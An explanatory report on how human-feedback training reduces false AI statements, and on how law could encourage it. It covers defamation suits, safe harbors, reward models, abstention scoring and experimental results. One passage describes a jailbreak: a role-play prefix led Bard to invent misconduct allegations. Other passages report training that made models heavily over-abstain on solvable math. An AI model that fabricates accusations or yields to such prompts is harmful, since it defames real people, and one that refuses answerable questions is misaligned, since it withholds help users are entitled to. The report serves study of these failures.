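# Human feedback in AI training as a legal means of reducing false AI speech

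## What would it mean to use human feedback as a legal lever?

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge the models' answers and then adjust the models toward the answers those people prefer. One aim of this feedback training is to reduce the models' false statements. On May 3, 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT falsely stated that the defendant was Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, and that the suit accused him of embezzling the foundation's money.

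Walters sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over that summary, and the ABA Journal reported that a Georgia judge ruled against him in May 2025. A court can award damages for a false statement after the event, but it can hardly order a chatbot's statement deleted, because a chatbot composes each answer afresh and there is usually no stored sentence to take down. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Walters and the journalist both typed the same prompts into ChatGPT the next day and could not reproduce the error. The company can change how readily its model produces sentences of that sort, and training is one of the main ways to do so. A law that attached consequences to training might therefore prevent false statements that nobody could have identified in advance.

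### Why a base model fabricates

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its developer feeds it an enormous collection of documents and adjusts it until it gives high probability to the words that come next. This training includes no separate check on truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the documents carry no labels marking statements true or false, so the model learns what fluent writing looks like and has to pick up facts in the process.

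Predicting likely text works well for spelling, which follows regular patterns, and large models rarely misspell. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but a model that hasn't learned the date can still produce a plausible sentence about it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes the version of this problem that matters for law. If a user asks a base model what some person was accused of, the likeliest continuation is an accusation, so the model generates one. The problem carried over into ChatGPT 3.5, which falsely stated that a court had found Lemley himself liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley is a law professor who writes about trade secrets, and he and his coauthors suspect that the model turned this association into a verdict.

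Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put a number on the problem. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random falsehoods, and they use the model as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that generating text is harder than passing this test. Roughly,

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements in the test

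The exact bound subtracts two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each correct date has 364 wrong ones. The second measures calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this correction is also small in a base model. When the training text gives no clue to a fact, the judge can do little better than guess at random, and the bound on generated errors approaches 100 percent. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should fabricate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts, even if all of its training text was correct.

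The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues derive applies to the base model and does not limit how far a developer can reduce errors afterward. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never err, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly, so training on prediction alone does not produce one. Later training can reward abstention, meaning declining to answer instead of guessing. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly on a learned measure of human preference. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF and related methods reduced fabrication.

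### Kinds of false and harmful speech

False AI speech means any false statement of fact that an AI system produces, and much of it gives no one grounds to sue. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three got it wrong, but no one had a legal claim. The same mechanism can also produce a false accusation of embezzlement, over which the accused person could sue.

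Defamation covers falsehoods that damage someone's reputation, including those made by combining true statements about different people. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's briefing, describes a summary by Microsoft's Bing that combined accurate information about two men. It began with Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and after the word "However," described the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. In another case, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown with search results, reported a nonexistent suit against the company by Minnesota's attorney general, and that customers then canceled contracts.

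False advice can injure people without harming anyone's reputation. Henderson and colleagues found that a Google search feature answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text from a medical page's list of what not to do. Publishers of such advice in print face fairly limited liability. A federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for depicting a deadly species as edible. Other courts have found liability for careless misstatements that led to physical injury, at least when they concerned objective, verifiable facts.

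Some harmful speech is not false. Encouragement to self-harm, for example, contains no factual claim to correct. A Belgian widow said that a chatbot named Eliza had encouraged her husband to take his own life after six weeks of conversation. Instructions for making a poison are more dangerous when they are accurate. Henderson and colleagues compare such output to the murder manual in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, where a court refused to treat detailed instructions for contract killing as protected advocacy.

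These differences affect what a law can require of human raters. A rater has to know a fact or look it up to catch a fabrication, but only has to recognize a request for poison and prefer a refusal. A company could have its raters handle dangerous requests thoroughly and check facts badly, and both would count as feedback training.

### The legal terms

In a defamation case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, that the defendant was at fault, and that the plaintiff's reputation suffered. A statement counts as published if it reaches at least one person other than the plaintiff. A man who asks a chatbot about himself and reads a defamatory answer therefore has no claim on that basis, but he may have one if a stranger asks the same question and gets that answer. A user who passes the answer on to someone else has also published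 it.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to prove negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The proof must also be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. Public figures include people famous enough to count as public for all purposes and people prominent in a particular controversy. OpenAI argued that Walters was both kinds of public figure.

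Fault is hard to prove because a model has no beliefs and no employee reads an answer before the user does. Quinn Emanuel calls it the largest obstacle for plaintiffs in these cases. The inquiry tends to shift from the false statement to the company's precautions, so the model's training becomes evidence. US courts are still hearing such cases. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost its bid to escape a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had generated about him.

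Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a chatbot that it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence," in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Product liability, which holds makers responsible for injuries from defective products, is sometimes strict. But according to Henderson and colleagues, courts have not applied it to pure speech, with one odd exception for aeronautical charts.

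Section 230 is the US statute that shields online services from liability for content provided by someone else, so a social network is not normally liable for a user's libel. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's content remains unsettled, though Henderson and colleagues think the new text a base model generates will often not be protected. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. US copyright law has one for websites that remove infringing material after a complaint.

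### The 2023 proposal and three ways to act on it

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argued that existing law "may inadvertently discourage human feedback to correct false speech by AI systems." For AI-generated speech, they would replace the search for a state of mind with an objective test of whether the company's design followed standard practices for reducing the risk of falsehood. A company that passed would get a safe harbor. They suggest the law could encourage feedback training, a procedure for handling complaints about persistent errors, and limits on what a model may say about sensitive subjects. They reject strict liability because they fear it would shut down a promising industry.

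The word "encourage" can stand for three different legal moves, and the 2023 article contains all of them.

The mildest way to use human feedback as a legal lever is to remove the penalties for acting on it. Suppose a company's raters keep flagging answers that accuse real people of crimes, and the company retrains its model in response. In court, the raters' records might help show that the company knew what its model could do. If the law removed this penalty, a good-faith attempt at correction would not make a developer liable when it otherwise would not be. The change would not affect the legal position of a developer that never collected feedback, or of anyone it defamed.

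Rewarding feedback training goes further, because it gives a company that does the training a protection its rivals lack. The safe harbor is one such reward. Its burden falls on the injured person, who may lose a claim that would have succeeded against a less diligent company.

If the law required training with human feedback, a company that skipped it would break the law even if its model never harmed anyone. Henderson and colleagues come close to suggesting such a requirement only at the end of their list, where they mention "encouraging or requiring" certain techniques for sensitive content, including RLHF.

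An argument for one of these moves does not carry over to the others. Evidence that the law punishes companies for correcting their models is a good reason to stop punishing them, but it does not show that the correction works well enough to justify immunity. A mandate needs still more support, since legislators would have to know which training to require, from whom, and how much the requirement would hinder methods they had not thought of. Negligence law makes these options somewhat less distinct in practice. If courts come to regard feedback training as part of reasonable care, using it will give companies a defense and omitting it will leave them more exposed to liability, even if no legislature has voted for either result.

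### Rules about process and rules about results

A further choice for all three is between a process rule and a result rule. A process rule depends on how the company trained its model. A result rule depends on whether the model was wrong in the case at hand, or on how often it is wrong overall. A duty to use RLHF is a process rule, and strict liability is a result rule. Negligence falls between them, since a case starts with a bad result and then examines the process. A German decision seems closer to a result rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that a Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them.

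A company can tell beforehand whether it has complied with a process rule, but it can comply and still have a model that fabricates. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard, which had been through safety training of a different kind, declined to answer when Henderson and colleagues asked what Henderson was accused of. When they put "Be a great private investigator" in front of the question, Bard generated detailed allegations of academic misconduct, with invented quotations. A process rule can also go out of date. The 2023 article describes several other ways to reduce falsehoods, including systems that only quote existing sources, systems that look up documents before answering, and automated checks on an answer before the user sees it. A company that used these methods would get no credit for them under a rule that named only feedback training, even where they worked better.

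Result rules leave the choice of method to the company, but they need a yardstick, and the choice of yardstick can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI published these figures in 2025 for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |

A regulator who counted right answers would slightly prefer o4-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Neither count measures how often a model defames a real person.

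Companies could also meet a result rule in undesirable ways. Henderson and colleagues expect that a developer worried about defamation might tune its model to produce only pleasant statements about people, or none at all. Training for pleasantness is easier than training for truth. In 2023, software could classify the tone of a text with more than 97 percent accuracy on a popular test, while automated fact-checking remained an open research problem. Such a model would rarely libel anyone, but it would also keep students from learning about the crimes of historical figures and could suppress true warnings about a sexual predator.

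Either kind of rule can offer a reward or impose a requirement. A legislature could grant a safe harbor to any model with a low measured error rate, however it was trained, or it could fine companies whose models exceed a maximum error rate. The safe harbor that Henderson and colleagues propose is based on process, so its value to someone in Walters's position depends on how much the approved practices reduce false statements.

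## How does human feedback change what a model says?

A language model can produce many answers to the same question, some more probable than others, and feedback training changes those probabilities. In the usual form of RLHF, a developer first trains the model to imitate answers that people wrote, then asks people to compare answers that the model generated, and finally adjusts the model toward the kind of answer they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these stages to turn the base model GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. According to Henderson and colleagues, OpenAI built ChatGPT in similar stages.

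### Demonstrations and comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. They chose people who did well on a screening test for spotting harmful answers and for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. These contractors, known as annotators or labelers, worked mainly on prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into earlier versions of the model. The researchers removed prompts containing personally identifiable information to protect the customers. That filter may also have removed many questions about named private people, the questions that matter most for defamation.

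In the first stage, annotators wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers word by word. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same technique that produced the base model, but on a small collection of good answers. The model learns to respond to a question instead of continuing the user's text. It can also learn to say "I don't know" if the demonstrations include that reply. But an annotator can't easily tell which facts the model has already learned, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that prolonged training on unfamiliar facts can increase fabrication.

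Annotators can compare answers the model itself has written. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had an annotator rank four to nine answers, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Annotators agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

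A ranking records which answer an annotator preferred but not why. Annotators can rank an answer lower because it invents a date or because its tone is rude. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to mark fabrications separately when they evaluated the models, but the training signal came from the rankings. The rankings also depend on the company's instructions. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the researchers prioritized helpfulness during training but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

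### The reward model

People cannot read every answer that a model generates during training, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards to choices. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

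The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, it predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.39, it predicts that people will choose A 80 percent of the time, which is odds of four to one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model captures more than the tastes of the people who trained it. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups used in training. A reward model can therefore predict fairly well what people outside its training group prefer. But because it predicts preference, an answer's truth affects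 its reward only to the extent that the annotators noticed and cared about it.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting

In the last stage, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, none with human labels, so the annotators' judgments influenced it only through the reward model.

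If the algorithm pursued reward alone, it could push the language model toward strange answers unlike any that the annotators had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is the model as it stood after the demonstrations. For each answer, the algorithm tries to maximize the average of

reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

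The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model might settle on one high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues added some ordinary text prediction to the training because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

This trade-off between reward and drift has an exact best solution:

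new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. At its optimum, feedback training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and a smaller β makes that factor more extreme.

Suppose a user asks for a stranger's birthday. The starting model invents a date 90 percent of the time and answers "I don't know" 10 percent of the time. Annotators prefer "I don't know" to an invented date in 80 percent of comparisons, so its reward is higher by log 4. The odds of "I don't know" then rise by a factor of exp(log 4/β), which equals 4^(1/β). With β = 0.5, the factor is 4², or 16. The odds were 1 to 9 and become 16 to 9, so the model now abstains 64 percent of the time and fabricates 36 percent of the time. Other values of β give very different results from the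 same comparisons:

| β | Odds of "I don't know" multiply by | Fabrication falls from 90% to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 89% |
| 1 | 4 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 3% |

A company that set β at 10 could truthfully report that it had used RLHF with competent annotators who mostly preferred honesty, yet its model would fabricate almost as often as before. Under the formula, training makes whatever answers the annotators prefer more likely, so fabrication would have become more common if they had preferred the invented date. Real training only approximates the optimum, and the reward model only estimates how annotators would have judged answers to each new question.

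The formula also suggests why feedback training is better at teaching abstention than at teaching facts. If annotators looked up one stranger's birthday and rewarded the right date, the model might learn it, but that wouldn't help it with the next stranger's birthday. A tendency to abstain on such questions can carry over to other strangers, provided that the model's internal activity differs between facts it has learned and facts it has not. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found such differences. Henderson and colleagues describe work in which a model's internal state held some information about whether its output was true, even when the output was false.

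### Why the reward must separate error from ignorance

The birthday example works because the annotators ranked an honest "I don't know" above an invention. Many scoring schemes give the two the same score. The consequences are easiest to see when a developer scores answers against an answer key, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −λ for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, an attempt earns on average

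p − λ(1 − p)

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

With no penalty, even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove the general point: if a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, abstention is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Their remedy runs the calculation backward. The developer chooses a confidence threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). (Their article prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but the formula gives 3.)

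The penalty λ sets how much worse an error counts than a missing answer. A false accusation of embezzlement does far more damage than the wrong title for a dissertation, so in principle its λ should be much larger. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the users. They would instead state the threshold in each question's instructions. The same model could then answer more cautiously as the threshold rises, and an outsider could check this by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds.

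Annotators' comparisons also imply a penalty for wrong answers, though nobody chooses it directly. Suppose annotators prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 80 percent of the time, as before, and prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward drops by log 19, or 2.94, from a right answer to an abstention, and by a further 1.39 from an abstention to a wrong answer. Dividing the second drop by the first gives λ = 0.47. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting, the model would do best to answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 32 percent. These preferences look sensible, but they would produce a reward that favored answering even when the answer had a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

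*TruthRL* (2025) compares three-way scoring in reinforcement learning with a two-way scheme that gives −1 to both a fabrication and an abstention. The training algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so equal scores do not steer the model toward abstaining rather than fabricating. Three-way scoring encourages abstention over fabrication by raising the score for abstention to 0.

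A fixed three-way scale can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes models that began abstaining heavily early in training and never recovered. Once a model answers "I don't know" on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same score, so the algorithm has no differences to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse mathematically and finds that the penalty for drifting can fail to pull the model back. It presents the result as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The fix it proposes resembles a method by Damani and colleagues, who reward a model for correct answers and for accurately reporting its confidence.

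Another approach varies the reward for abstention from question to question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies it to search agents, which are models that look things up before they answer. The developer estimates the model's chance p of answering a question correctly, then sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p. If p is 0.8, abstaining earns 0.2 and an attempt earns 0.8 on average. If p is 0.1, abstaining earns 0.9. A further adjustment during training guards against collapse. In a scheme like this, people supply the questions, the answer key and the reward scale, but they don't have to compare answers.

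### Training without a reward model or a human rater

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same human comparisons as RLHF but drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best solution also works in reverse. Anyone who knows an answer's old and new probabilities can calculate the reward that would have produced the change:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

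The shared term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put this expression into the formula and adjust the language model itself until the formula fits the annotators' choices. In the birthday example with β = 0.5, the odds of "I don't know" rose by a factor of 16. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 16, or log 4, which the formula converts back to the original 80 percent preference.

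Each step of DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments when the model ranks the rejected answer higher. The developer does not have to generate new answers during training, which saves a lot of computing. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DPO did at least as well as a standard version of RLHF. A statute that named only RLHF might exclude DPO, although annotators do the same work for both.

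With AI feedback, a model does some of the judging that people would otherwise do. The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes training an assistant to be less harmful without human labels for harm. People write a short list of principles, called the constitution. In the version that Henderson and colleagues describe, the model answers a request, reviews its answer against the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. An AI model can also replace the annotators, using a written rubric to choose between pairs of answers. The developer then uses those choices in the same kind of preference training. A company that changes its principles can generate new judgments without hiring people to label everything again.

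An AI judge, like a human rater, can spot a dangerous request more easily than a false statement. If its training has the same gaps as that of the model it judges, it may miss that model's fabrications. *Constitutional AI* claims to eliminate human labels for harm, which is a narrower achievement than eliminating human checks on fact.

Automated fact-checking gives the judge outside evidence. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward based on comparing an answer with retrieved documents. The model gets no reward if the check finds any incorrect content, however well the rest reads. An alternative that gave partial scores was unstable because the scores responded to style and to the checker's mistakes. In the same experiments, training on scores from an AI judge of general answer quality increased fabrication in long answers. A developer can therefore make serious use of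 AI feedback and still make its model less accurate if the judge scores general quality.

Fact-checking rewards depend on what the retrieved documents contain. For a question about a private person, there may be few documents or none, and the designer has to decide how to treat a claim that the documents neither confirm nor contradict. A fabricated libel is typically an accusation that no source supports, so a check that penalized only contradicted claims would miss much of what defamation law covers.

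### What developers report using

Developers still use human comparisons, along with a large amount of machine-made material. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning, and text and images that other AI models generated. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on safety and testing, adds that Anthropic uses crowd workers to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and test the model by trying to provoke bad answers. Anthropic also aims this later training at the values in a written constitution, so people influence Claude by writing standards for its answers as well as by choosing between them.

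Google (2026) reports that it used human-preference data, among other material, to train its Gemini 3 Pro family after the base stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* listed the same category of data in November 2025.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on other human contributions. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company and its vendors create training data, and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of real office work. It also lists synthetic data from three earlier OpenAI models but does not mention comparisons or ratings by people. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model can follow the company's written policies because reinforcement learning trains it to reason before answering. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers but does not say how much of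 it consisted of judgments on answers.

An outsider can't tell from this how much of a model's behavior comes from human judgments. Neither Anthropic's training summary nor OpenAI's gives the share of feedback that came from people, and "preference data" can mean choices made by an annotator or by another model. The summaries also omit the quantities that determined the result in the birthday example, such as how often annotators preferred abstention and how strongly the company penalized drift.

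A law that uses the term "human feedback" would have to specify which human contribution counts. If it required people to compare answers, it would cover DPO but not training on feedback from AI judges, an answer key or automated fact-checking. If it accepted any human influence, almost every developer would qualify, since people write the principles, set the penalty for errors and decide which documents the fact-checker may consult. A drafter could also require human judgments of factual accuracy. That would be closer to the goal of reducing false speech, but annotators would need the time and sources to check each claim.

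A company may combine feedback training with two separate safeguards, retrieval and output filters. Retrieval means looking up documents before answering, and it does not change what the model learned in training. An output filter is software, separate from the model, that checks a finished answer.

### Paid annotators and users

"Human feedback" can come from paid annotators or from users. Annotators work under instructions. A company can train them, give them time to look things up, ask several of them about the same answer and measure how often they agree. It can also choose the prompts, so it could ask for thousands of comparisons of answers to questions about private individuals if it wanted to reduce libel. But annotators did not ask the original question, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that an annotator who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the user wanted.

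Users know what they wanted, and some know the facts. A journalist with the complaint in hand can see that a chatbot's summary of it is wrong. But most people ask questions because they don't know the answer, and a user who believes a fluent fabrication may well give it a thumbs-up. Users also rate answers only when they choose to. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is a weaker signal than a comparison because it doesn't show which alternative the user would have preferred, and the developer needs a further step to turn it into training data.

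Users can contribute to training without judging a model's answers. In the InstructGPT project, hired annotators judged answers to prompts that came mostly from customers. Anthropic may train on a user's chats and coding sessions if the user submits feedback with a thumbs button or otherwise allows it. OpenAI may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. A company that trains on conversations doesn't necessarily learn whether any of the answers were true.

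A complaint about a particular falsehood is more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating because it can identify the false statement and explain what is wrong with it. It may also affect what the law treats the company as knowing. A complaint can come from someone who never used the chatbot. The person a false answer accuses is often best able to correct it, but the company won't reach that person through a panel of annotators or a thumbs button. To learn from such a complaint, a company needs a way to receive it, someone to check it, and a procedure for turning it into training examples that cover similar questions about other people.

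## How much does it reduce false and harmful statements?

In experiments on short factual questions, feedback training has cut models' wrong answers by half or more. Most of the reduction came from trained models declining questions they would otherwise have got wrong, and they still gave almost as many right answers as before. In longer answers, trained models made fewer false claims and kept most of the true ones. Some training methods work much better than others, and a method can do well on one measure of error and poorly on another.

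### What counts as fewer errors

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right. The table compares it with three altered versions of itself.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong share of attempts | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | −20 |
| Abstains on 50 questions at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% | −10 |
| Abstains on 50, mostly ones it would get wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30% | +20 |
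| Knows more facts, never abstains | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | +20 |

Random abstention halves the number of wrong answers, but it also halves the number of right ones, so the answers the model does give are no more reliable than before. The last two versions have the same net score (right answers minus wrong ones), although one makes 15 false statements and the other makes 40. A student might prefer the version that makes 40, because it also gives more right answers, but someone worried about libel would prefer the more cautious one.

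Researchers also use "hallucination rate" to mean different things. In *TruthRL* it is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an independent test of factual recall, it is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. By the second formula, the original model and the better-informed one both score 100 percent because neither abstains, even though the better-informed one makes 20 fewer false statements. A law that set a maximum hallucination rate would have to define the term.

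Long answers need another measure, since a biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Researchers split the answer into claims, check each one against documents, and report the share that the documents support. They also need to count the supported claims, because a model could get a perfect share by writing only one true sentence.

### Early results

Ouyang and colleagues ran the first large test, which compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model it came from. They looked at tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from a text the user supplies. GPT-3 made up information in 41 percent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 percent. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference comes from feedback training, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the demonstrations and the rankings. The test also measures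 faithfulness to a supplied text, which is easier to achieve than accuracy about the world.

TruthfulQA tests accuracy about the world with 817 questions written to elicit popular falsehoods. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to them about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to give that reply instead of a falsehood.

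OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's own factual tests, but the two models also differ in their base training, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The report also compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF, which does isolate it. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. On multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 did equally well on average with and without RLHF, which suggests that the training mostly changed how the model used what it knew and added little knowledge.

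TruthfulQA is a limited test of whether a model will defame people. A model does well on it by not repeating sayings such as "you can't teach an old dog new tricks," but a fabricated accusation against a stranger is usually new. OpenAI also did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. RLHF does not always improve scores, either. *More RLHF, More Trust* (2024) reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell in the models it tested.

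In these projects, people judged answers for general quality, and truth was one consideration among several. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues instead had a model write several answers to the same prompt, used software to estimate which were more truthful, and trained the model on the resulting preferences, with no human labels. The prompts concerned 355 well-known people and 200 medical conditions. The researchers kept 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions out of training so they could test whether the model had become more accurate in general or only about the people and conditions it was trained on.

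*FLAME* (2024) confirms that this kind of training can make biographies more accurate when the model learns from its own answers, scored for factual accuracy. But it also reports that training the model to imitate answers written with the help of retrieved documents increased fabrication.

### Short answers

*TruthRL* provides the clearest comparison between general feedback training and training aimed at truth. Its researchers started with two small models, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both had already been through their makers' own feedback training, so the experiment measures what a different reward adds to an ordinary chatbot. The researchers trained the models on one set of questions and tested them on that kind of question and on three other sets. These are the average results for Llama, in percent, when it had to answer from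 memory:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 32 | 53 | 15 | 62 |
| Further ordinary RLHF | 21 | 58 | 22 | 74 |
| Two-way scoring (right or not right) | 37 | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Three-way scoring | 31 | 21 | 49 | 40 |

Three-way scoring, which ranks abstention above a wrong answer, cut wrong answers by 33 percentage points. Abstentions rose by 34 points and right answers fell by only one point, so the model mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Two-way scoring produced the most right answers and the most wrong ones because it trained the model to guess every time. Further RLHF reduced right answers by about a third and raised wrong answers by five points. All three methods are forms of reinforcement learning, yet the share of wrong answers ranged from 21 to 63 percent.

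The same experiment helps to separate the effects of training and retrieval. Giving Llama relevant documents without the new training raised its right answers from 32 to 38 percent but left its wrong answers at 54 percent. With both the documents and three-way scoring, Llama got 44 percent right and 19 percent wrong, so the documents mainly added right answers, while the training mainly removed wrong ones. Qwen benefited more from the documents alone, which reduced its wrong answers from 61 to 47 percent.

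The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. In this table Llama had documents to consult and answered questions of the kind it had trained on:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

For every 100 questions, the first increase, from −0.5 to 0, removed between seven and eight wrong answers and about one right answer. The next increase removed fewer than four wrong answers and six right ones. A rule requiring the fewest possible errors would push developers toward the bottom row and beyond, where users lose more and more correct information for each error avoided.

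Badly designed training can go much further in that direction. R-Tuning, one of the methods that *TruthRL* uses for comparison, teaches a model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on questions it has repeatedly failed. Before this training, Llama solved 83 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. Afterward it abstained on 91 percent of them and solved 2 percent. Its error rate fell from 16 percent to 6, but it was useless for the task. Three-way scoring avoided this problem and left the model slightly better at math.

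*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found much the same pattern with a different reward, an all-or-nothing fact check, applied to Qwen3, a newer Alibaba model. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 percent and the model abstained on 55 percent of questions. When it did answer, it was right 40 percent of the time, up from 22 percent. When the researchers told the trained model to guess every time, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten any facts.

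### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can give an answer and state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), train models to do this accurately. The model reports a confidence q between 0 and 1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90 percent confidence earns −0.81, but a wrong answer with 10 percent confidence earns only −0.01. If the model's true chance of being right is p, it does best by reporting q = p, and it then earns p² on average. More accurate answers always earn more, so the model still has a reason to try.

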